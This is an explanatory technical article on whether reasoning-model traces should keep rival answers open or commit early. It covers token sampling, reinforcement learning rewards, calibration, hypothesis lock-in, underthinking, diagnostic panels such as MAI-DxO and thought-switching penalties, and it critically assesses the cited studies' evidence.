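# Should reasoning traces keep rival hypotheses alive or commit early to one answer?

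## What a reasoning trace is and where rival answers can be kept

A reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought, is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models are large language models trained to write such text at length, because working through intermediate steps usually produces better answers to hard problems in mathematics, programming or medicine than answering at once. The practice began in 2022 as a way of prompting ordinary language models. OpenAI made it part of training with o1, released in September 2024, and other developers followed.

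A reasoning trace can run to thousands of words and often includes more than one candidate answer. Some researchers want the trace to keep several candidates open until something in the problem gives a reason to choose between them. Others think most of the trace is waste and want the model to settle on one answer early. Two other groups would get the alternatives from outside a single trace, either by sampling many traces and taking a vote or by having a program search a tree of partial traces.

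In an example adapted from *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a patient has pain in the lower right abdomen and a fever. Suppose a model gives appendicitis a probability of 0.5, a kidney stone 0.3 and some third cause 0.2. These figures are illustrative, and the patient has only one of the three conditions. Appendicitis is currently the model's most probable answer, and the other two are rival answers.

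### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model processes the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler, which is an ordinary piece of software, draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. Then the model runs again. In the notation of Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, the probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is a product of such steps:

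π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a single draw changes the odds for the rest of the text. Suppose the trace has reached the words "the most likely cause is" and the sampler draws "appendicitis". Sentences about an inflamed appendix then become more probable than sentences about the urinary tract. The sampler would have drawn the kidney stone three times in ten, and the same model would then have continued differently. The model can still return to the kidney stone later, because the symptoms remain in the prompt. Eventually the model emits a marker that closes the trace, and it then writes the final answer one token at a time, with the question and the whole trace as context.

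Temperature controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. The sampler divides the model's raw score for each token, z, by the temperature T, and a function called softmax then turns the results into probabilities. Dividing by T has the same effect as raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. If the three diagnoses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when the model is about to name one, the temperature changes them as follows.

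| Temperature | Appendicitis | Kidney stone | Third cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The table applies only to a single draw. Temperature affects every token of a trace, and no similarly simple formula gives its effect on the diagnosis at the end of a long trace. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually suggest values between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly so that the model explores alternative paths and partly because it can get stuck in loops at low temperatures.

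Most samplers also exclude the least probable tokens. For Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, *DoubtLess* (2026) lists recommended settings of a temperature of 0.6, a limit of the 20 most probable tokens, and a "top-p" of 0.95, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. A rival that either cutoff excludes at a given step cannot appear at that step, however often one samples.

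What, then, does it mean that a model "gives" appendicitis 0.5? Arzhantsev and colleagues define the probability of an answer a by adding up over every trace z that could lead to it:

m(a | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(a | x, z)

The probability of an answer is the sum, over all possible traces, of each trace's probability times the probability that the answer follows it. Models with very different traces can give the same total. In one model, every trace ends undecided, and the final draw gives appendicitis half the time. In another, the reasoning in every trace settles on one answer with certainty: appendicitis in 50% of traces, a stone in 30%, and the third cause in 20%. Someone who read a single trace from each would find doubt in the first model and confidence in the second.

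### What the training rewards

Much of the training of reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts a question, a program checks the final answer against a known solution or runs the submitted code on tests, and training makes successful outputs more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on one of the first open reasoning models, describes this method in detail. DeepSeek rewarded the initial version, R1-Zero, for giving a correct final answer and for putting the trace and the answer in their proper places. It deliberately did not constrain the content of the reasoning. For R1 itself, the company added a reward for keeping the trace in one language.

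The algorithm compares attempts at the same question. DeepSeek's setup sampled 16 outputs per question and gave each one an "advantage", which is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the patient has a kidney stone, and 5 of 16 outputs say so. Leaving the format reward aside, those five get a reward of 1 and the other eleven get 0. The average is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the advantage is about +1.5 for each correct output and −0.7 for each wrong one. Each output's advantage applies to the entire output, including the trace. A trace that carefully compared all three diagnoses and a trace that never mentioned appendicitis receive the same +1.5 if both end in "kidney stone".

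So the reward shapes the trace only indirectly, through the trace's contribution to answers that score well, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out. Rival answers stay in the text if writing them down helps the model answer correctly, or if nothing in training removes them. The check can also be crude. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a program may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. For example, a checker that compares strings exactly would reject "acute appendicitis" where the record has "appendicitis".

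### Measuring answers and traces

The most common score for a model is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses the formula pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, which assumes that the attempts are independent and that each succeeds with probability p. For the patient with the stone, pass@1 is 0.3, so pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

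Two models can have the same average pass@1 over a set of questions but different average pass@10. Suppose one model gets each of two questions right half the time. Its pass@1 is 0.5 and its pass@10 is above 0.99. A second model always solves one of the questions and never the other. Its pass@1 is also 0.5, but its pass@10 is no higher, because extra attempts never produce the right answer to the question it fails. Pass@k therefore roughly measures whether a model can still produce the right answer. Picking that answer out of the k attempts requires a checker or some other way of choosing.

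A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. When a calibrated model gives patients a 0.5 probability of appendicitis, about half of them have it. A common way to measure calibration is to sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A model that gave every patient with abdominal pain the hospital's overall rate for each diagnosis could be well calibrated but of little use to any of them.

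Researchers use a forced answer to find out what a model would answer partway through a trace. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the trace after a given sentence, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and add an opening such as "Therefore, the final answer is", which the model then completes. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the answer changes. If the patient's trace yields "kidney stone" after sentence three and "appendicitis" from sentence nine onwards, sentence nine is the commitment point, after which the forced answer no longer changes. *Drop the Act* (2026) instead puts the commitment point at the first place where the forced answer is correct, even if the model later abandons that answer.

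A forced answer shows what the model would give if it stopped now, but whether a rival is still open depends on what happens if it continues. After sentence five, the forced answer might be appendicitis almost every time, but half of all continuations might consider the urinary tract and end with the stone. The stone would then be an open alternative, meaning a rival with a real chance of becoming the final answer. A trace can also keep mentioning the stone long after every continuation leads to appendicitis. Telling these cases apart takes many continuations from the same point, because the trace's wording alone is not enough.

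Monitorability concerns the people and programs that oversee a model. The British government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines it as the degree to which one can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For traces, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, ask only that the text state the key factors that shaped the answer, since no text could record every detail of the computation. If the patient's age tipped the model towards appendicitis, a monitorable trace mentions age. A trace could list all three diagnoses and still fail this test by leaving out why the model chose one of them.

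### Three things that go by the name of diversity

Papers on this subject often use the term "diversity" without specifying what varies. Three different things can vary, and an argument about one may not apply to the others. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) provides a task taxonomy with a category for each.

Rival answers arise when one answer is right and the model is unsure which. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, and so does the question of what is wrong with the patient. Variety in the final answers to such questions has no value in itself, and Jain and colleagues accordingly list no desirable diversity for this category. Alternatives matter while the model is still reasoning, because a model that stops considering the kidney stone too soon may reach the wrong diagnosis.

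A reasoning trace can contain several methods but only one candidate answer, or several candidate answers reached by the same method. Two solvers counting the divisors of 196, for example, can use different methods and both get 9. One lists all the divisors, and the other factors the number as 2² · 7² and multiplies (2 + 1) by (2 + 1). *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counts two solutions as different approaches if they differ in mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem or in viewpoint, such as coordinates versus classical geometry. It does not count changes of wording, notation or layout.

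Some questions have several valid answers, such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country." The doctor who suspects either appendicitis or a stone might order a blood count or a urine test, and Puri and colleagues treat both as appropriate. A model that always gives the same valid answer to such a question makes no mistake, but it narrows what its users see. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) separates two explanations for this behavior, that the model has lost the other answers or that it merely favors one. To distinguish them, the paper proposes adding facts to the question that rule out every answer except one the model neglects, then checking whether the model produces it.

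The same patient can fall under more than one of these headings, depending on the question. The diagnoses are rivals if the question is what the patient has, but all three are good answers if it is which conditions a doctor should consider. Puri and colleagues use the second question to score answers on DDXPlus, the medical dataset among their three. A result about listing possible conditions does not automatically apply to choosing a single diagnosis.

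### Where the rivals can be

Suppose one diagnosis is right and ruling out a kidney stone too early would be a mistake. The model, or the system around it, could keep that possibility in four places.

The most obvious place to keep rival answers is the text of a single trace. The model writes that appendicitis fits best, that a stone would also explain the pain, and that a third cause remains possible. It may also attach numbers. In a sample output from Puri and colleagues, a trace ranks tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis and gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Once the stone is in the text, every later token can depend on it, and anyone with access to the trace can read it. But the full trace is not always available. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google returned only summaries of the reasoning for the commercial models that Foster (2026) queried for *Do Language Models Mix?*, a study of whether models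 can randomise their choices. The written numbers also may not match how often the model gives each answer. Foster's models did not reliably choose at the rates the prompt prescribed, so a model that writes 0.3 for the stone may not choose it in three samples out of ten.

Rival answers can also be kept across separate samples. Each of ten traces may cover only one diagnosis, but on average five will end with appendicitis, three with a stone and two with the third cause. This spread is visible only across the whole set. Self-consistency returns only the most frequent answer and discards the spread.

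In tree search, an outside program keeps the rival answers. It stores several partial traces, scores them, and has the model extend only some. One branch might explore a problem in the appendix and another a problem in the urinary tract, but the model is given only one branch at a time. Some versions score a branch by the answer it is heading toward, as in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026). Whether the stone remains a candidate depends on the program's scores and on how many branches its compute budget allows.

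The last place a rival answer can be kept is the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes each token. When the sampler draws "appendicitis", the text doesn't record the 0.3 probability the model had just computed for the stone. The model may continue to represent the stone internally without writing about it, and a reader of the trace can't see this. But Korbak and colleagues point out that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, results from later layers can return to earlier layers only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough chain of reasoning about the stone would therefore have to pass through the text at some point, though not necessarily in words a reader would recognise.

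The four positions disagree about where a system with limited computation should keep its rival answers, and how long it should keep them before it commits. Advocates of open traces want the model to write the stone down and keep it in the trace until a finding rules it out. Those who favour early commitment would drop it from the text as soon as further writing is unlikely to change the answer. Supporters of voting accept traces that each consider only one answer, provided there are enough traces, and supporters of tree search let the program that scores the branches decide which answers to keep. None of the four proposes keeping rivals in the activations, but a model that has stopped writing about the stone may still represent it there.

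## The case for keeping rival answers open within a trace

The argument for keeping rival answers open is that a first guess tends to reinforce itself, because opening a trace with a guess makes text that agrees with it more probable. This does no harm if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, the model tends to write reasons for it. Each reason becomes context for the next, so the model ends up defending an early error instead of testing it.

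Testing a guess takes at least one competitor. Suppose the patient with abdominal pain and a fever also has blood in the urine. Suppose too that blood appears in 80% of patients with a kidney stone but in only 20% of those with appendicitis or the third cause (invented figures, like the earlier ones). A model that is considering only appendicitis may note, correctly, that the condition sometimes causes blood in the urine, and carry on. A model that has kept all three diagnoses can multiply each probability by the chance of the finding:

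- Appendicitis: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- Kidney stone: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- Third cause: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11. The finding is compatible with appendicitis, yet it makes the stone the leading diagnosis. Advocates of open traces need only assume that a model compares findings against the stone more reliably when the stone is named in the text, not that the model does this arithmetic.

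### The lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, give the worry about early guesses a mathematical form, which they call hypothesis lock-in. Their account has three stages:

1. On reading the question q, the model draws a first hypothesis, h₀, according to the probabilities it gives the possible answers.
2. The model writes a trace of B tokens. It draws each token conditional on q, h₀ and the trace so far.
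3. The model gives an answer and a stated confidence, using the question and the whole trace.

The result depends mostly on two further assumptions. The first is that stated confidence rises with the consistency of the trace, meaning the share of its tokens that support h₀. The second is that the probability of a supporting token never falls as the trace grows. Expected confidence therefore never falls as B increases. Accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on whether h₀ was right.

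As a result, the overconfidence gap (average stated confidence minus accuracy) grows as the trace gets longer. If the first guess is right for half of all patients, and accuracy stays at 0.5 while average confidence rises from 0.6 after a short trace to 0.95 after a long one, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.45. All of the harm falls on the patients whose first diagnosis was wrong.

Several of these assumptions are idealised. A real language model doesn't draw h₀ as a separate step, and Hiremath and Hiremath treat the first few tokens of the trace as its equivalent. Stated confidence probably depends on other factors besides consistency, such as the wording of the prompt and habits from training. The least realistic assumption is that the first guess settles whether the answer is right. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise their answers partway through, especially when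 they meet strong contrary evidence or are told to reconsider.

If that last assumption held exactly, nothing written after the first guess could change the answer, and it would make sense to stop writing. The paper's remedy is a stopping rule, CABStop, which ends the trace when stated confidence exceeds a separate estimate of accuracy by a set margin, but the paper does not test it. The case for open traces depends on lock-in being a strong tendency that a rival answer in the text can still overcome.

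Hiremath and Hiremath also measured confidence at different reasoning budgets. They wrote 47 trap questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, and put them to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with no special training in long reasoning. They set the budget through the prompt, then asked the model for its confidence between 0 and 1. In the table, average confidence is the accuracy plus the gap they report.

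| Instruction | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Structured, step-by-step solution | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

These numbers barely support the lock-in model. The tested model's confidence was already near its maximum before any reasoning, so it could hardly rise. Accuracy improved much more, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was half as large at the largest budget as with no reasoning. The gap widened between the second and third rows, but mainly because accuracy fell.

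The prompt that asked for several approaches did best, but this is weak evidence for open traces. Its lead over two or three sentences of reasoning was under one percentage point, and it asked for several approaches to a problem rather than several candidate answers.

The data are also thin, since only 42% of all replies contained both a usable answer and a usable confidence, and a model that is unsure may be more likely to give an unusable reply. The paper also reports calibration errors between 0.015 and 0.104 for these runs. These figures can't be right, because an average of absolute gaps across confidence bins can't be smaller than the overall gap, which was never below 0.245. The paper's conclusion that calibration was worst after brief reasoning is based on those figures.

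One example does look like lock-in. When asked whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A, the model wrongly answered yes with a confidence of 1.0, both with no reasoning and after a few sentences of reasoning.

### How often early commitment accompanies errors

If lock-in is common, many wrong answers should come from traces that settled early. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons in text about images. For multiple-choice questions the model had answered wrongly, they scored every option at five points: before the trace, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and at the end. This method is similar to the forced-answer method that Scalena and colleagues use to find commitment points, but coarser. In 33.8% of the wrong traces, the wrong option the model eventually chose was ahead by the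 midpoint and stayed ahead until the end.

On average, the correct option began slightly ahead, at 0.285 to 0.268. A quarter of the way through the trace, the wrong option led 0.285 to 0.266. The lead was small, but the rest of the trace didn't reverse it.

The 33.8% figure shows only that early commitment and error occur together. Pan and colleagues give no comparable rate for correct answers, and correct traces may well settle as early or earlier, since easy questions need little deliberation. About two thirds of the errors came from traces that settled after the midpoint.

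A second experiment by Pan and colleagues comes closer to identifying a cause. They kept the finished trace and changed only the step in which the model writes its answer, shifting some of its attention from answer-related text to relevant parts of the image. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.6 percentage points on average. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the change corrected between 7% and 18% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made between 1% and 3% of right answers wrong. So either the text was pulling some answers away from what the image supported, or the model was giving the image too little weight. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it reduced attention to the text and increased attention to the image at the same time. It also didn't examine traces that had settled early separately from the rest.

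Stronger causal evidence comes from puzzles. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) gave models grid puzzles such as Bridges, in which the solver links numbered islands without crossing lines, and Undead, in which the solver places monsters among mirrors. They used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to label the mistakes in traces from DeepSeek V3.2. Premature commitment, which they define as adopting a provably wrong configuration and persisting with it for at least three steps, appeared in 32% of 455 failed traces. On its own, this figure also shows only that premature commitment and failure occur together. A trace could have up to three labels, and repeated reasoning, where the model goes over the same moves without meaningful variation, was about as common, at 33%.

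The researchers then introduced mistakes deliberately. In the control condition, DeepSeek V3.2 had to continue from roughly the first 15% of a correct solution. In the premature-commitment condition, it had to continue from a start that was wrong from the first move but didn't yet break any obvious rule. Accuracy fell by 20.8 percentage points on Bridges and 11.3 on Undead, with 300 puzzles for each. (These figures come from the paper's detailed results; its introduction puts both drops at about 11 points.) This shows that, at least for one model and two kinds of puzzle, a wrong start causes more failures, even though the model is free to abandon it.

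In another of their conditions, the planted text twice followed a wrong path and then backtracked before the model took over. Accuracy didn't measurably change, whereas it fell a lot when the planted text was still following a wrong path at the handover. This is some of the best evidence for keeping rival answers open, because it suggests that exploring a wrong possibility does little harm as long as the model then abandons it.

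But the harm from a bad start doesn't show that a model can avoid one by keeping its options open. Maniparambil and colleagues tried 11 prompt variants on Bridges, including instructions to plan and worked examples of recovering from mistakes. None significantly improved results on the hard puzzles, and most worsened them. If open traces help with such puzzles, prompting for them may not be enough to get them.

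### When the answer comes before the trace

A model might also commit to an answer before the trace begins. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In 210 runs with various system prompts, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and it made no clear recommendation in the other 6. It recommended driving in 9 of the 105 runs with a reasoning trace and 1 of the 105 without, so reasoning first helped only a little.

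Jo then looked for the answer in the model's activations, using a second language model trained to answer questions about them. Just before the recommendation appeared, the second model answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with only 17% of the time on unrelated text. It also answered "walk" at that point in five of the six runs in this sample that ended in "drive", which would fit with walking being the default and longer reasoning occasionally overriding it.

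The activation results show a correlation in a small sample, on one question and one small model, and Jo calls them preliminary. The experiment did not alter the activations to test whether the answer would change. Cox and colleagues (2026), whom Jo cites, altered activations from before the reasoning began and flipped the answer in more than half of cases. This is evidence that the model's internal state affects its answer, but it doesn't show whether a first guess in the text does too.

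These results help the case for keeping rivals open by supporting the claim that models often reason towards an answer they already favour. But if the preference is in place before the first sentence, writing down a rival may not change it. The word "drive" was rarely missing from Jo's traces, and at 89 of the 110 places Jo probed, the nearby text contained both "walk" and "drive". One trace Jo describes came close to the deciding fact by raising the possibility that the car was already parked near the car wash, but it continued without settling the matter. Keeping a rival open therefore requires the model to check what would follow if the rival were true, as well as mention it.

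### Exploring alternatives and stated confidence

For models trained to reason at length, most evidence suggests that longer reasoning reduces overconfidence, whereas the lock-in model predicts an increase. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, including some in which they answered fewer questions correctly.

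To find out why, the researchers edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. They had GPT-4.1 cut the exploration of alternatives, the revisions and the backtracking, leaving only text that directly supported the final answer. R1-Distill then read the shortened trace and gave its answer and confidence again. The table shows the effect on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Lower calibration error is better.

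| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA calibration error | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.491 | 0.195 |
| Without words such as "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.500 | 0.341 |
| No trace | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.457 | 0.359 |

Removing the exploration almost quadrupled calibration error on TriviaQA and raised it by three quarters on NonambigQA, to about the level of a model with no trace. The model also became worse at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Removing only the hedging words harmed calibration less and improved that ability, so the benefit of exploration doesn't seem to come just from a more tentative tone.

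An example from Yoon and colleagues suggests how weighing a rival answer can affect a model's confidence even when the model never adopts it. On a history question, the model correctly favours Cleisthenes throughout, but its confidence drops when it considers Pericles and recovers as it rejects him.

This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the text and observed the result, but it covers only one model and a bundle of behaviours. The edit removed self-corrections along with rival answers, so the effect of each is unknown. It also left accuracy almost unchanged, so for factual questions of this kind, the experiment supports keeping rival answers in the trace to keep confidence calibrated, but not to get more answers right. Longer reasoning alone isn't enough, since forcing the models to continue by appending "Wait" didn't reliably improve calibration.

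This evidence rules out the claim that reasoning always breeds overconfidence, but some reasoning may still do so. In the ordinary models that Yoon and colleagues tested, calibration generally did not improve over a trace and sometimes got worse. They did not test Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the lock-in experiments, but it is also an ordinary model. When the researchers showed ordinary models three sample traces full of second thoughts, calibration improved on both sets of factual questions, which suggests that a trace's content matters more than its length. For GLM-4-32B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

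### Competing diagnoses in medicine

Medicine is a good example of why to keep rival answers open, because evidence arrives in stages. A doctor who settles on appendicitis at the first examination will interpret every later result with that in mind, an error medical writers call premature closure. The doctor also has to choose which tests to order, and a test is useless if a positive result is equally likely under every candidate diagnosis. A urine test is useful for the patient in the example because blood is four times as likely with a stone as with appendicitis. A doctor who considers only appendicitis can't make that comparison, and so can't judge which tests are useful.

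Microsoft designed its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, to keep rival diagnoses open. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" lists the three most likely conditions, with probabilities, and updates the list after every finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that best distinguish between the leading candidates. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. The other two roles watch costs and check the panel's work for errors. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis.

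MAI-DxO uses instructions to get a list of rival answers, whereas Puri and colleagues' Multi-Answer RL trains a model to write one. MAI-DxO keeps only three candidates open and has a threshold for settling on a final answer.

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a medical diagnosis tool the company announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient, and another model released further findings only on request. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives 22% for general physicians without reference materials and 36% for those who could use textbooks and internet searches. On a second set of cases, from American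 emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

These were simulations, and they did not establish any effect on patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. The doctors were also generalists, whereas hospitals would usually send such hard cases to specialists or a team.

Nori and colleagues (2025) compared the same models with and without the MAI-DxO panel. This is a better test of open traces than the comparison with doctors, who differ from MAI-DxO in far more than how they handle rival diagnoses. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly with a simple prompt and 81.9% as a panel, a difference of about ten cases that was not statistically significant. The average cost of testing fell much more clearly, from $7,850 to $4,735 per patient. Most of the other models did gain significantly in accuracy,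 and the weaker ones gained most. o3 may have gained less because it already considered several diagnoses in its own trace, though its high starting score also left less room to improve.

Even these gains can only be credited to the panel as a whole. The 2025 experiments varied whether the system could ask questions or order tests, whether it had a budget, and whether several panels worked in parallel. None of them removed Dr. Hypothesis or Dr. Challenger while keeping the rest of the panel, so they don't isolate the effect of tracking rival hypotheses.

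Nori and colleagues credit those two roles based on cases they read by hand. In one, a hospital patient had swallowed hand sanitiser. With the simple prompt, o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. In the panel, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxin from inside the hospital in the first round. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The case shows how a rival hypothesis can redirect an investigation, but the role that watches costs also pushes the panel to ask questions before ordering tests. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to run the same panel with no challenger and with Dr. Hypothesis naming only its leading diagnosis.

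## The case for committing early

The argument for committing early starts from a limited token budget. Suppose a model can write 8,000 tokens, has thought of six approaches to a problem, and needs 2,000 tokens to complete each one. If it divides its tokens evenly, each approach gets about 1,300 and the model finishes none of them, even if all six would have worked. If it tries one approach at a time and moves on only when that approach fails, it can finish four. Advocates of early commitment accept that a model will sometimes commit to the wrong approach, but they argue that an unfinished line of reasoning rarely yields an answer, and that every sentence about a rival uses tokens the model may need to finish.

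On easy questions, long reasoning improves accuracy very little. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. Qwen3-8B answered 95.9% correctly with reasoning off and 98.1% with reasoning on, using an average of 1,588 tokens per question when reasoning. The more serious claim is that on hard questions, switching between lines of reasoning makes answers wrong.

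### Underthinking

In January 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, introduced the term "underthinking" for abandoning a promising line of reasoning before finishing it. (Aggarwal and colleagues use the same word for reasoning too little on hard problems, which is a different fault.)

The researchers counted switches by having Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, search each response for expressions such as "alternatively" and classify each one as a real change of direction or just a habit of style. They counted the text between two real changes as one thought. One response by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, contained 25 thoughts. On average, wrong responses had 418% more switches than correct ones and used 225% more tokens.

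The researchers also checked whether the abandoned thoughts could have worked, since frequent switching could mean that the model had found no workable approach. They gave each thought, along with the problem and the correct answer, to two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A thought counted as correct if at least one of the two was fully confident that it could lead to that answer. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

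Judging errors may account for much of that figure. In a test on 90 thoughts, the two models wrongly approved about 18% of those that had led to wrong answers. If such errors were independent, the models would have a 75% chance (1 − 0.818⁷) of approving at least one thought in a response made up of seven wrong ones. Some responses contain many more thoughts.

The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct thought:

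ξ = (1/N) · Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

N is the number of wrong responses, Tᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. In the response with 25 thoughts, the first thought was correct and ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so its score is 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946. A wrong response with no correct thought scores 0, on the grounds that the model didn't understand the problem. Higher scores are worse, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model is weak. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B-Preview (65.4% to 58.2%) but answered more problems correctly (92.5% to 84.3%).

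Wang and colleagues then reduced switching directly with a thought switching penalty (TIP), which subtracts 3 from the raw score of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This divides the odds of such a word by about 20, so a probability of 0.3 becomes about 0.02. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested the penalty on four other models in *SteadyThought*. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition.

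| Model | Tested by | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Wang and colleagues | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wang and colleagues | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Wang and colleagues | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Peng and colleagues | 27.5% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Peng and colleagues | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Peng and colleagues | 60.4% | 62.5% |
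| Qwen3-32B | Peng and colleagues | 67.1% | 67.5% |

Six of the seven models improved, but five of those six gained less than 3.3 points, which is the value of one problem. The model on which the inventors had tuned the penalty gained the most. The penalty cut DeepSeek-R1's switching words from 13.8 to 5.7 per response and raised its accuracy by one point, so most of the switches it prevented can't have done much harm. Peng and colleagues measured average gains between 0.05 and 1.75 points across four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and responses stayed about as long as before.

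With the penalty, QwQ-32B-Preview's pass@16 on AIME 2024, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts, rose from 62.7% to 74.0%. This suggests that a system can consider different hypotheses across samples while each trace commits to one.

### Preventing only premature switches

Penalizing words that signal a switch in approach discourages good switches along with bad ones. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds of puzzle (logic grids, planning problems and an arithmetic game) for which a program can check whether a partial solution could still succeed. About half of the steps that switching words would mark as underthinking abandoned an approach that could no longer succeed.

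*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores a thought before intervening to keep the model on it. When a word such as "alternatively" appears, a process reward model, which is a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps, scores the thought the main model is leaving. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch and inserts a sentence encouraging the model to pursue the thought further. It does this at most three times per problem.

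Reported accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model, and from 79.5% to 86.7% for QwQ-32B. The grading seems to matter, because intervening at every switch, up to the same limit, slightly lowered the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2025.

But the results are fragile. With a threshold of 0.69 or 0.71 instead of 0.70, QwQ-32B scored 73.3%, which is worse than with no intervention. There is no obvious reason for 0.70 to help when both neighbouring values do harm, so the gain is more likely due to chance on a set of 30 problems. In the main comparison, all ten SmartSwitch scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 also correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30, as they would in a single run, but the paper describes averages over 32 responses.

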